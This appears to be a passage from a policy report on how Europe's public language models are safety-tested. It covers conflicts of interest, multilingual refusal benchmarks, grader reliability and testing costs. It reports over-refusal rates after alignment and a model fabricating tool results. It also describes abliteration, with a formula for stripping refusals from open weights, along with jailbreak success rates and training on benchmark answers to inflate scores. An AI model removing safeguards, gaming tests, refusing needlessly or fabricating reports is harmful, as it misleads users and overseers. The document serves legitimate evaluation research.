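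Total headcount is a poor way to compare these bodies. The BSI has well over a thousand employees, far more than the AI Office, but a dozen people who had tested models for dangerous capabilities would matter more. Six countries now want such people for national work, and the AI Office is recruiting too.

### When the tester also builds models

Inria calls itself a neutral actor that can work with everyone on the safety of AI models. It is a public institute and does not depend on selling models, which supports the claim, but it also trains them. In 2025 an Inria team released Gaperon, a family of French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters. Training the largest on 2 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Unless the research exclusion applies, Inria is probably a provider under the AI Act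 as well as a member of INESIA, which is meant to help regulators apply the Act.

Inria has other interests in the success of French AI. It coordinates the research part of the national AI strategy, and it worked with GENCI on France's bid for an EU-backed AI computing centre. GENCI provides computing time for French public models and helped produce the ranking that compares models in French. Someone else would therefore need to check any Inria evaluation of a French public model, although none of this shows that anyone has altered a result.

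Excluding everyone who builds models would be a mistake, however, because building them teaches people how tests can mislead. The Gaperon team deliberately continued training some versions of its models on data that included questions and answers from common benchmarks. Their scores rose to competitive levels, but their writing got somewhat worse. An evaluator who has done this knows how little a good benchmark score can mean and what to look for in someone else's training data.

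Ministries can have the same conflict:

- **Spain.** The digital transformation ministry sponsors ALIA, and AESIA is attached to it.
- **Germany.** The economics ministry funded the project that produced Teuken, and the Federal Network Agency belongs to its portfolio.
- **Netherlands.** The economic affairs ministry put €13.5 million into GPT-NL and is also responsible for the digital infrastructure inspectorate. The data protection authority is independent of it.
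- **Poland.** The digital affairs ministry paid for PLLuM, oversees NASK and drafted the bill for the new AI commission.

France's DGE has a conflict of interest because it helps to lead INESIA while also being responsible for helping French businesses grow. A report that a French model was dangerous would be important to its evaluation work but unwelcome in its work supporting business. The SGDSN has less commercial interest in the result, but as a security body it has reasons to keep troubling findings secret.

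The AI Act requires national supervisory authorities to act independently and without bias. This rule applies to AESIA, for example, but not to INESIA itself, which is not a supervisory authority. France could close the gap by publishing rules on who may test which model and when INESIA must release its results. Open weights also provide a practical safeguard, because a foreign laboratory can repeat the test on the same files. This works only if INESIA publishes its prompts, tools and scoring method, which it may have good reason to withhold for tests involving weapons.

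### Sharing evaluators across Europe

A country can avoid much of this conflict by having another country test its models. For example, INESIA could test ALIA, and NASK could test Apertus. ANSSI and the BSI already worked together on joint advice about AI programming assistants, published in 2024, and France and the Commission can already use the international network to agree on methods.

The AI Act also provides for shared testing centres, called Union AI testing support structures. France coordinates TestAI, which the Cour des comptes describes as the only project preparing for them. The centres are meant to test products for national authorities that lack the equipment or skills. They can also give the Commission and the AI Board independent technical advice, which could include advice on an AI model.

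The EU already helps to fund test sites for health, farming, smart cities and manufacturing, which are separate from the planned centres. Developers use them to try out their own products, and start-ups can do so free of charge. The sites are of little use for finding out whether a language model could help someone make a weapon.

Under the Act, member states can also call on experts on the Scientific Panel for help with enforcement, and may have to pay for it. This would suit a small country that needed a specialist for a month, but it would not increase the number of evaluators.

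France's Cour des comptes has proposed a formal group of "evaluators" that would bring together regulators, certification bodies and test centres to advise on AI policy. A European version could keep a list of who can test for each risk and which providers they have worked for. The AI Office needs this information when it appoints outside experts, so compiling it once would save work.

Countries would add more capacity by lending staff to the AI Office than by sharing lists. The Commission can already take on national officials as seconded experts, whose home employers keep paying their salaries, so the AI Office would not have to compete on pay. If each of the six countries in the table lent three qualified testers, the 18 of them could test 11 models a year at 72 person-weeks per evaluation. That is roughly all of Europe's main public models.

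Governments would probably resist, because 18 people is a large share of a small field and each country wants its own experts nearby in a crisis. Security services are also reluctant to share what they know about weapons, even with allies. Starting the pool with public models would avoid some of these problems. The testers could work on downloaded copies from their own offices and share cyber tests before the more secret ones, and no company would have to trust six governments with an unreleased model.

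## What public developers have tested themselves

Among the four main public projects, only the Apertus team is known to have tested whether its models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. OpenEuroLLM and the EuroLLM team have published many scores for knowledge, reasoning and translation. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) has trained ALIA to refuse dangerous requests, which is useful but does not show what the model could do if someone removed the refusals.

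### Prelude and EuroLLM

The OpenEuroLLM consortium warns that its Prelude 9B model has no refusal behaviour and that it has neither filtered the model for safety nor aligned it (trained it to behave as people want). The published evaluations include Belebele (reading comprehension), Global MMLU and INCLUDE (knowledge questions in many languages), and MultiBLiMP (grammar). The consortium gives more detailed results for German, Norwegian and Finnish. None of the tests it names in the announcement measures bias, toxicity or dangerous knowledge.

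Prelude has no safeguards to test, but the OpenEuroLLM consortium could still test it for dangerous capabilities. The consortium keeps a public tracker of Prelude's scores and could add a set of chemistry and hacking questions at any time. It would be best to do this before releasing the instruction-tuned version, since a model that follows instructions is much easier to misuse.

*EuroLLM-22B* reports tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and translation, but none of bias or harmful requests. The lack of safety tests is more surprising because the model already has a chat version. The team also stopped after instruction tuning and skipped the training on ratings of responses that usually gives a model much of its caution.

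The base model's card, *EuroLLM-22B*, warns that the model may produce harmful content or false statements because nobody has aligned it to human preferences. NVIDIA's *utter-project / eurollm-9b-instruct* repeats the warning for the smaller chat model. This leaves the testing to whoever builds on EuroLLM, which a large company can manage but a town hall that wants a chatbot probably can't.

### ALIA and Salamandra

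BSC has done more to make its chat model safe. For the June 2026 version of ALIA, BSC-LT prepared about 18,000 safety prompts in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English. People wrote the first examples, covering 12 categories of harm such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and other developers' models turned these into many more attack prompts. Several models then answered each prompt, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model, rated how harmful the answers were. BSC trained ALIA to prefer the less harmful ones. About a quarter of the preference data was for safety, and most of the rest was meant to make ALIA more helpful.

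This is similar to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, except that BSC used the attacks as training material. BSC-LT lists better resistance to attacks among the new version's improvements but gives no figure for it in that list. A success rate for attacks before and after the training would be much more informative, provided the attacks were new, because a model usually does well on prompts that resemble its training data.

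BSC also has an internal bias team. The base model's card, *ALIA 40b*, cites two standard bias datasets. One is BBQ, a set of questions designed to bring out stereotypes about age, gender, ethnicity and similar characteristics. The other, by Sheng and colleagues, tests how a model continues sentences about people from different groups.

According to the same card, BSC works with AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, on legal audits of its processes, and with a Catalan observatory for AI ethics on ethical audits. BSC mentions the audits when describing how it collected the training data, so this is evidence that outsiders have looked at BSC's procedures, but not that they have tested ALIA's output.

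BSC-LT provides the chat model "as is" from an experimental research project, with no warranty that it suits production use or complies with regulation. The Spanish government says companies and public administrations already use ALIA. If both statements are right, each of those organisations needs to test the model for its own purpose, but it is unclear how many have done so.

### The same benchmarks across several models

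The most useful safety comparison of Europe's public models comes from a competing project, Apertus. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus 1.0 in 2025, they ran the same benchmarks on EuroLLM, BSC's smaller Salamandra model, Germany's Teuken and Italy's Minerva. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer model's results on the same tests.

The table combines the two sets of scores, in percent. ToxiGen measures whether a model can recognise implied hostility towards a group. Half of its examples are hostile, so guessing would score about 50. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. "Direct" requests are plain ones, and the overall score also includes jailbreaks, which are human-written tricks for getting around refusals. Higher is better for BBQ and ToxiGen, and lower is better for HarmBench.

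| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 80.5 | 86.8 | – | 29.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 67.6 | 81.8 | 1.3 | 26.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 67.4 | 70.3 | 10.3 | 31.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 63.9 | 80.2 | 16.2 | 35.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | 66.3 | 82.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 65.0 | 51.5 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Salamandra 7B | 63.9 | 81.3 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
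| Teuken 7B | 57.9 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Minerva 7B | 45.7 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 87.4 | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.4 | 85.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

The EuroLLM models resisted harmful requests best, although their developers report no alignment stage. They most likely learned to refuse from the American and Chinese models that generated many of their training answers. These scores are for older versions. In December 2025 the EuroLLM team released new chat versions of both sizes, trained on a new set of examples, and nobody is known to have published HarmBench scores for them.

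Apertus 1.5 8B almost always refuses a plain harmful request, but 31.5% of the jailbreaks succeed. The overall score is much closer to the jailbreak figure because jailbreaks count about five times as much as direct requests. The team chose not to train version 1.0 to resist jailbreaks, because anyone can remove such training from an open model. It expected companies to add filters to their products instead. This is sensible engineering, but it again leaves safety to the people who deploy the model.

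More refusals also made Apertus less helpful. The team used OR-Bench, a collection of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure how often the model refuses when it shouldn't. On the hardest part of the test, the 8B model refused 3.6% of requests after instruction tuning and 81.5% after alignment. For the 70B model, the figure rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the requests do deserve a refusal, so the true error rate is lower. A company frustrated by these refusals may well fine-tune the model to refuse less and weaken the useful refusals too.

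Scores also depend on who runs a test and how. Xu and colleagues report that the 8B model's ToxiGen score rose 11.4 points between versions 1.0 and 1.5, from 70.4 to 81.8. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues had reported 80.2 for version 1.0, which would make the gain only 1.6 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same in both reports, so a general change in scoring probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Rerunning the test on both versions would settle the question and require only a few GPUs.

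### Testing Apertus by hand

The work on Apertus 1.5 included testing by hand as well as benchmarks. Before release, the safety team tested each candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and its findings could stop the release. The testers posed as users with an innocent interest in a subject and kept returning to it over several conversations. They had also tested version 1.0 by hand in some of the same areas and found nothing serious enough to delay it.

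For version 1.5, the team also tested copies whose refusals it had removed, using a technique called abliteration. Developers compare a model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. The average difference gives a direction, r, that is closely linked to refusing. They then remove that direction from the activity, x, wherever it occurs:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

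where r has length 1. The model keeps nearly everything else it learned but mostly stops refusing. Attackers can do the same to any open model, so for judging misuse this version matters more than the official one.

For the weapons tests, the team imagined a moderately skilled person working at home. The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none that the testers examined was complete enough to follow at home or added anything to what is on the web. The team left out biological weapons, which require special equipment to make, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to get. Xu and colleagues argue that such tests are important for frontier models but not a main concern for a model of this size.

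Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested how useful the candidate models were for cyberattacks. It found them of limited use, well below other common open-weights models, and too unreliable at producing output in a fixed format to automate an attack. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, also evaluated their cyber capabilities. Spiez Laboratory, the federal centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, received early access to assess weapons risks, but Xu and colleagues attribute no specific finding to it. Swiss state bodies therefore have a role in testing Apertus, even though the country has no dedicated testing institute.

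The weakest test, on manipulation, checked whether Apertus could write influence-campaign posts and short articles that free AI-text detectors would not flag, and it could not. But people on social media rarely run what they read through a detector. A better test would measure whether the posts change anyone's mind, which requires human participants and takes much longer.

Xu and colleagues summarise most of these findings in a few sentences. They withhold the test criteria, which could help an attacker, and offer the full review on request. This precaution is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether "the test cases examined" means ten recipes or a thousand. The project's own safety team decided whether the outside findings were serious enough to block the release.

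### Comparison with systemic-risk testing

The next table compares the known tests with what the Code of Practice requires for systemic-risk models. "Unclear" means the developer has done related work, but the evidence does not show whether it ran the test.

| | Prelude 9B | EuroLLM-22B | ALIA-40B | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | none known | none known | none known | questions and hand tests |
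| Biological weapons | none known | none known | none known | questions only |
| Cyber offence | none known | none known | none known | questions and outside tests |
| Loss of control | none known | none known | none known | none known |
| Harmful manipulation | none known | none known | none known | limited hand tests |
| Safeguards | has none | preview version, by the Apertus team | unclear | benchmarks and hand tests |
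| Tests with refusals removed | no refusals to remove | none known | none known | yes |
| External evaluators | none known | Apertus team, for benchmarks | audits of BSC's processes | three organisations given access |

The Apertus team has gone much further than the law requires of a model below the systemic-risk threshold. If a later version crossed the threshold, the team would still need to add a good deal of testing, starting with loss of control. To check that it had covered the main dangers, the team used two lists of AI risks, one from NIST, the American standards institute, and one from the industry group MLCommons. It completed most of both lists and disclosed the gaps, such as a benchmark on emotional attachment to chatbots that it did not finish in time. Neither list has a category for a model that escapes human control, so even completing both would not have shown that this risk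 was missing.

Tests for loss of control also require a model to act as an agent, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether Apertus can use tools over several turns. They did not train it to act as an agent either, so it would probably do badly on such tests. But someone else could train it further to use tools better, and the team's results would not cover the improved model.

The weapons tests have the same problem. Abliteration removes refusals but adds no skill, and the Code also expects testers to try methods that add skill, such as fine-tuning. The hand tests therefore give a fair idea of what Apertus offers someone who spends an afternoon removing its safeguards, but much less idea of what a patient attacker could achieve by retraining it on chemistry papers.

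### Whether such tests would be out of proportion

The best argument for testing less is that public models are too weak to justify the 72 person-weeks that a full evaluation might take. A university group could do a lot for Maltese or Basque in that time. Orange Cyberdefense's finding supports this argument. Xu and colleagues also say that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, with alignment second.

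A model's limited general ability protects people only if the model is also weak in dangerous subjects, and general benchmarks can be misleading about that. Xu and colleagues ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Random guessing would give a score of about 25%.

| Model | WMDP |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.7% |
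| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 45.8% |

The larger Apertus model is level with Llama 3.3 70B and well ahead of a newer, smaller Qwen model. Apertus trails every comparable open model in programming and mathematics, but on this kind of knowledge it matches or beats some of them. This is no cause for alarm, because WMDP scores tend to rise with general knowledge, and answering a question about a pathogen is far easier than growing one. Llama 3.3 has also been available to download since 2024, so Apertus gives attackers little that they did not already have. But only a test could establish this, and the equivalent scores for Prelude, EuroLLM-22B and ALIA-40B are missing.

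The developers could fill these gaps themselves with a quick screening test, which would also suit the AI Office. BSC already evaluates ALIA with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free testing program, and the Apertus team uses its own version of it. Running WMDP on ALIA should take an engineer a day or two at most. A project that has used millions of GPU hours for training seems to have no good reason to skip this first step.

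### Openness as a way to check claims

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can do whatever testing the developers leave out. The comparison by Hernández-Cano and colleagues shows that this can work. The Apertus team has also released checkpoints from each training stage, so anyone can confirm that most of the excessive refusals appeared when preference training began. The project collects studies of what happens inside its models, including failed experiments, on a public platform called Apertus Claritas. In one study, researchers worked out why a method for detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activity worked on a Llama model but at first failed on Apertus.

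Outside testers found faults in Apertus 1.5 before its release. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models a month beforehand, mainly to see whether they were ready for use in products. One company, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that made the 70B model continue generating text after a tool call and fabricate the tool's result. In a chatbot that looks up benefit payments, this could have produced convincing but false amounts. The Apertus team's own tests had missed the fault. Open weights alone would not have brought these testers together. They had early access, and many had a reason to look for faults because they wanted to use the model.

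Whether people check a model depends largely on whether they gain from doing so. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that outsiders have too little incentive to look for safety problems and report them, and no formal process for doing so. It proposes paying for reports, as software companies do for security flaws. The Apertus team has offered a public place to report bad answers since version 1.0, which provides the process but not the incentive. EuroLLM-22B is likely to attract fewer volunteers than Apertus. The page for its base model shows about 2,500 downloads in a month, and most of those users probably want to translate or summarise text.

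Open data and code cannot replace testing, because someone still has to think of the right questions to ask the model, and its developers may not. In every case study in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), red teams found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. The red teams did not cover every risk either, so a model that has passed both kinds of test can still behave in harmful ways its developers did not expect.

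Outside checks go out of date quickly. Within a few months, the EuroLLM team replaced the versions that Hernández-Cano and colleagues had tested, and each fine-tuned copy of a public model is in effect a new version. If developers reran a small set of safety tests for every release and published the prompts they could safely share, outsiders would have specific tests to repeat. The Apertus team already does much of this for its benchmarks, and the other three projects could copy its set-up because the code is also public.

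## Testing safety in Europe's many languages

Public models exist largely to serve languages other than English, but most of the published safety scores for them come from English prompts. Those scores are weak evidence of how safe the models are in Maltese or Basque, because a model may refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another.

### How well safety training transfers

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests using examples, most of which are usually in English. The refusals carry over to another language if the model processes a translated request in much the same way as the original. In a language where it was trained on little text, a model may process a harmful request well enough to answer it but fail to detect the harm.

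*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) measured this in 12 EU languages. Its test set, RefusEU, has 1,400 harmful requests per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud, hate and indiscriminate weapons. The table shows how often, in percent, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models gave a harmful answer.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
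|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| German | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| French | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Czech | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 7.4 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 5.6 |

The smaller model almost never gave a harmful answer in English but did so for about a third of the requests in Slovenian and Latvian. With 1,400 prompts, the sampling error is at most about 2.5 points, far too small to explain the gap. The larger model's gap is only a few points. *CultureGuard* (2025), which compared nine languages, also found larger gaps in small models. Prelude 9B and the smaller EuroLLM and Apertus models are in this size class.

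Official support for a language seems to help too. Meta officially supports the first six languages in the table for Llama 3.1. Polish is an exception, since Llama 3.1 does well in it without official support. The previous version, Llama 3, officially supported only English. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that the 8B version of Llama 3 gave 52 unsafe answers to about 315 prompts in Italian and nine in English.

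The best commercial models have largely closed the safety gap between English and other languages, at least widely spoken ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested each model on 670 prompts in English and in three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum 1.00 in English and overall. Twelve weaker or older models scored 0.03 lower on average when the other languages were included. Because the combined score includes the English prompts, the gap between English and the other languages is a third larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

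A model can be less safe in English than in other languages, and a good average score can hide a serious failure on one subject in one language. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) ran their M-ALERT benchmark of 15,000 prompts per language in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. None of the ten models they studied closely gave safe answers at least 99% of the time in all five languages. Llama 3.1 8B did worst in English, mainly because only 55% of its English answers about propaganda were safe, compared with 93% or more in the other languages. Similarly, only 68% of Llama 3 8B's Italian answers about tax crime were safe.

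### Safe answers and confused ones

A model can also look safe in a small language because it does not understand the question. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque that ALIA partly funded, gives an example. Three people judged the models' answers to 50 prompts, some unsafe and some that only looked unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe answer to 8% of the unsafe prompts in Basque, while the much more capable 70B model did so for 20%. The study attributes the smaller model's low figure to its poor grasp of Basque.

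When the researchers trained the smaller model on Basque text and English instructions, its rate in Basque rose from 8% to 24%. But its rate in English also rose, from 4% to 16%, so the extra training probably weakened its refusals as well as improving its Basque. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the test used only 25 unsafe prompts, so 8% would be two answers and 24% would be six.

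*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It checked answers that an automatic grader had labelled harmless. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70% of these answers in English were genuine refusals, compared with 23% to 61% in six other languages. Many of the rest were misunderstandings or unusable text.

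Testers should therefore count refusals and failed answers separately. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, does this by scoring both the safety of an answer and the quality of its language. A model that produces harmless nonsense in Maltese today may give harmful answers once its Maltese improves, even if its safety training hasn't changed. Public projects exist to make such improvements, so they need to repeat the tests after each one.

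### Choosing harms and writing prompts

Building a test for one language starts with deciding which harms depend on language. A model's knowledge of chemistry is largely the same whichever language people use, so testers can measure it once, in the model's best language. Refusals need testing in every language, and so does manipulation, because persuasive propaganda in Maltese requires good Maltese. A publicly funded model that does poorly on English benchmarks could still be among the better open models at manipulation in smaller languages, since its developers have put extra work into those languages.

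Translation is the cheapest way to get prompts in many languages. For M-ALERT, Friedrich and colleagues ran each English prompt through three translation systems, and a program picked the best result. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate an English test set into 16 languages, producing about 29,000 items in total. Annotators rated a sample of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. The sample had 50 items per language, split between the test set and the much larger training set, so people checked only a small fraction of the test set.

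A fluent translation can still be a poor test if it refers to people, places or laws that mean little locally. *Schützen* (2026), a Bulgarian and German benchmark, therefore adapted 3,663 existing prompts for each country. For instance, a question about visiting a Chinese labour camp became one about Belene, a communist-era camp in Bulgaria. The benchmark also added 315 prompts per language on sensitive national subjects. One bilingual speaker did the first translation and a second checked the whole set.

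*BabelSafe* (2026) derives its categories and 51,000 test items from 17 regional sources of AI rules, working directly in each of 13 language settings without machine translation. This suits local law better, but scores are hard to compare across languages because the prompts differ. A test for all of Europe probably needs a shared translated core and a smaller local set for each country.

RefusEU, M-ALERT, PolyGuard and *Schützen* together cover 15 of the EU's 24 official languages. Maltese, Irish and Estonian are among the nine missing. Wider coverage is possible. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kanepajs and colleagues translated prompts into all 24, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests Apertus in dozens of languages, including Basque and Catalan.

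### Grading the answers

The next step is to decide which answers are harmful. Many studies use an automatic grader, a language model instructed to make that judgment. This costs very little, but the grader may itself be weak in the language being tested.

RefusEU's results depend on two such graders, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, and GPT-4o-mini decides when they disagree. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, reports that Llama Guard supports eight languages. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17. Neither list includes Slovenian or Latvian, the two languages with the highest rates of harmful answers. The true rates could be higher or lower, although grader error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

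*Schützen* offers the best evidence that safety does transfer. It tested 15 models, and almost all gave safe answers more than 95% of the time in both Bulgarian and German. It concludes that safety training transfers well between countries with similar norms.

But these scores come from Llama Guard 3, which did badly when the researchers compared it with human annotators. It agreed with them on 88% of 1,462 Bulgarian answers. The published precision and recall imply that the annotators considered about 11% of these answers unsafe, so a grader that called every answer safe would have agreed with them slightly more often. They also imply that Llama Guard caught only about 7% of the unsafe answers in Bulgarian and about 18% in German. GPT-4.1 caught more, but still only about a quarter in each language. The models' near-perfect scores are therefore partly the result of using a grader that rarely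 calls anything unsafe.

Automatic graders can work well in larger languages. In the Llama 3 study, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 counted similar numbers of unsafe answers in Italian, 52 and 56. In smaller languages, some graders fail to return a grade at all. *AfriGuard* found that up to 70% of gradings failed or were blocked for unsafe prompts in African languages.

Researchers often skip the checks that would reveal such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automatic graders in multilingual work. Eight did not compare the graders with human judgments or reference answers, and others did so only in English, where the graders are least likely to fail.

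### Measuring agreement

Human graders disagree too, so testers have two people grade each answer and then calculate how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of answers on which the graders agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people grade 1,000 answers, each calls 5% of them unsafe, and they agree on 950. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. Despite their 95% agreement, each person calls safe half of the answers that the other calls unsafe. The annotators for Kumar and colleagues reached 0.46 on a similar measure, so even people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

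Kappa can also make a grader look worse than it is. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade the same answers across a total of 25 languages. The average kappa was only about 0.3, and it was lowest in languages with little training text. But every answer was correct, so a good grader would accept nearly all of them and chance agreement would be very high. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 even though its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results in mathematics are more worrying, since its kappa of 0.24 corresponds to verdicts that matched only about 80% of the time. None of the tasks concerned safety. Along with kappa, testers should publish the raw agreement and the number of unsafe answers each grader found.

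### The joint testing exercises

The international network of AI safety institutes has tried much of this process. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first pilot in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B and general benchmarks for mathematics, reading and knowledge, and showed that the institutes needed to align their methods, according to slides from Korea AISI.

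The second exercise, on safety, was led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with the EU and France taking part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weights models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, of which only English and French are official EU languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and adversarial attacks.

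Human graders found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Scores in other languages were generally lower than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Protection against adversarial prompts was the weakest area.

The automatic grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. The 8.3% figure for French overstates the problem, because the French team found 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and more disagreement on whether they counted as refusals.

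The exercise also showed that the right answer can depend on a country's law. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluator pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested misuse there. In the EU, the poem is under copyright until the end of 2035.

The network treats the safety results as indicative, because it mostly ran each test once and had few annotators per language. The method is more useful to Europe than the scores, because European institutes could reuse the public annotation guide and prompts to test models in Slovenian or Maltese.

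### What it would cost to cover every official language

Suppose a tester wants to cover 24 official languages and five risk areas, with 200 prompts for each combination. This gives

24 × 5 × 200 = 24,000 responses

for each model. If two people grade every response and take three minutes each, the grading takes 24,000 × 2 × 3 = 144,000 minutes, or 2,400 hours. That is about one and a half years of work for one person, or 50 hours each for two people per language.

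Someone also has to adapt and check the prompts. The next table assumes that adapting a prompt takes ten minutes and checking it takes three, that the graders disagree on a tenth of the responses, and that an hour of work costs €40.

| Task | Hours | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or adapting 24,000 prompts | 4,000 | €160,000 | once |
| Review by a second native speaker | 1,200 | €48,000 | once |
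| Double grading | 2,400 | €96,000 | for each model |
| Third opinion on disagreements | 120 | €4,800 | for each model |

Testing the first model would cost about €309,000, and testing each later one about €101,000. Adding Catalan, Galician and Basque would raise both figures by an eighth.

With 200 prompts per risk area, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four points. This is precise enough to find a gap like the one in Slovenian but not to show that one release is slightly safer than the last.

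Automatic grading could reduce the cost, but people would still have to read a random sample of the answers the grader called safe. A grader like the one in *Schützen* would call most unsafe answers safe, so people who read only the flagged answers would miss them.

### Who could do the work

The AI Safety unit, with 38 staff in July 2026, could not do this alone. The public model projects have many of the people and resources it lacks. OpenEuroLLM has collected text in all the EU's official and co-official languages, and its partners include universities with language researchers in many countries. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has written safety prompts in the languages of Spain. Its *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that safety transfers poorly between languages and describes safety tests in English, Spanish and Catalan. NASK, the Polish institute where two of RefusEU's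 three authors work, already has a test set for half the official languages.

These groups could grade each other's models rather than their own, with a Finnish university grading ALIA's answers in Finnish and a Spanish one grading Prelude's in Spanish. The graders need to know the language and the local law but do not have to be AI engineers. The AI Office could choose which harms to test for, check the statistics and keep some prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

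The Commission also employs translators for all 24 official languages, including Irish and Maltese. They could review prompts and grade answers for a week or two, which would be especially useful for languages with few independent researchers. They would need training and a limit on their hours, because the work involves reading a lot of disturbing text. They would be less help with Basque, so the Commission would have to rely on groups in Spain for that language.

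### What the law requires and who pays

The AI Act does not specify the languages in which providers must test general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models must use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, and the Commission could argue that these include tests in the languages a model is meant to serve. Providers of the current public models have no duty to test for systemic risk in any language. The template for training-data summaries covers the languages in the data but not how the model behaves.

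The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their test data to reflect the geographical and functional setting in which people will use them. English tests alone could hardly meet this requirement for a chatbot that helps a Slovenian office decide on benefits. But the rule does not apply until December 2027, and the duty falls on the chatbot's provider.

The Code of Practice does not list languages either. Its signatories must consider a model's foreseeable uses, so a developer that advertised support for 24 languages would struggle to justify testing its safeguards only in English. None of the four main public projects has signed the code.

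The EU has funded some of the groundwork through the Digital Europe Programme, which co-funds OpenEuroLLM, and through the recovery funds and EuroHPC computing time used in the Basque study. No EU programme is known to fund safety tests across all 24 official languages. By the estimate above, a checked set of prompts in all of them would cost about €208,000, just over 2% of the €9 million the Commission plans to spend on outside safety evaluations.

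## The European Commission as both funder and supervisor

The European Commission helps pay for OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM and enforces the AI Act's rules for both. Staff in the AI Office handle the funding and the enforcement under the same director. Nobody appears to have documented a case of the Commission treating a model it funded leniently. But it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there has been little opportunity for favouritism to occur or be noticed.

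### Where the two lines of authority meet

The Commission set up the AI Office inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires the Office to evaluate general-purpose models and investigate breaches of the AI Act. It also requires the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

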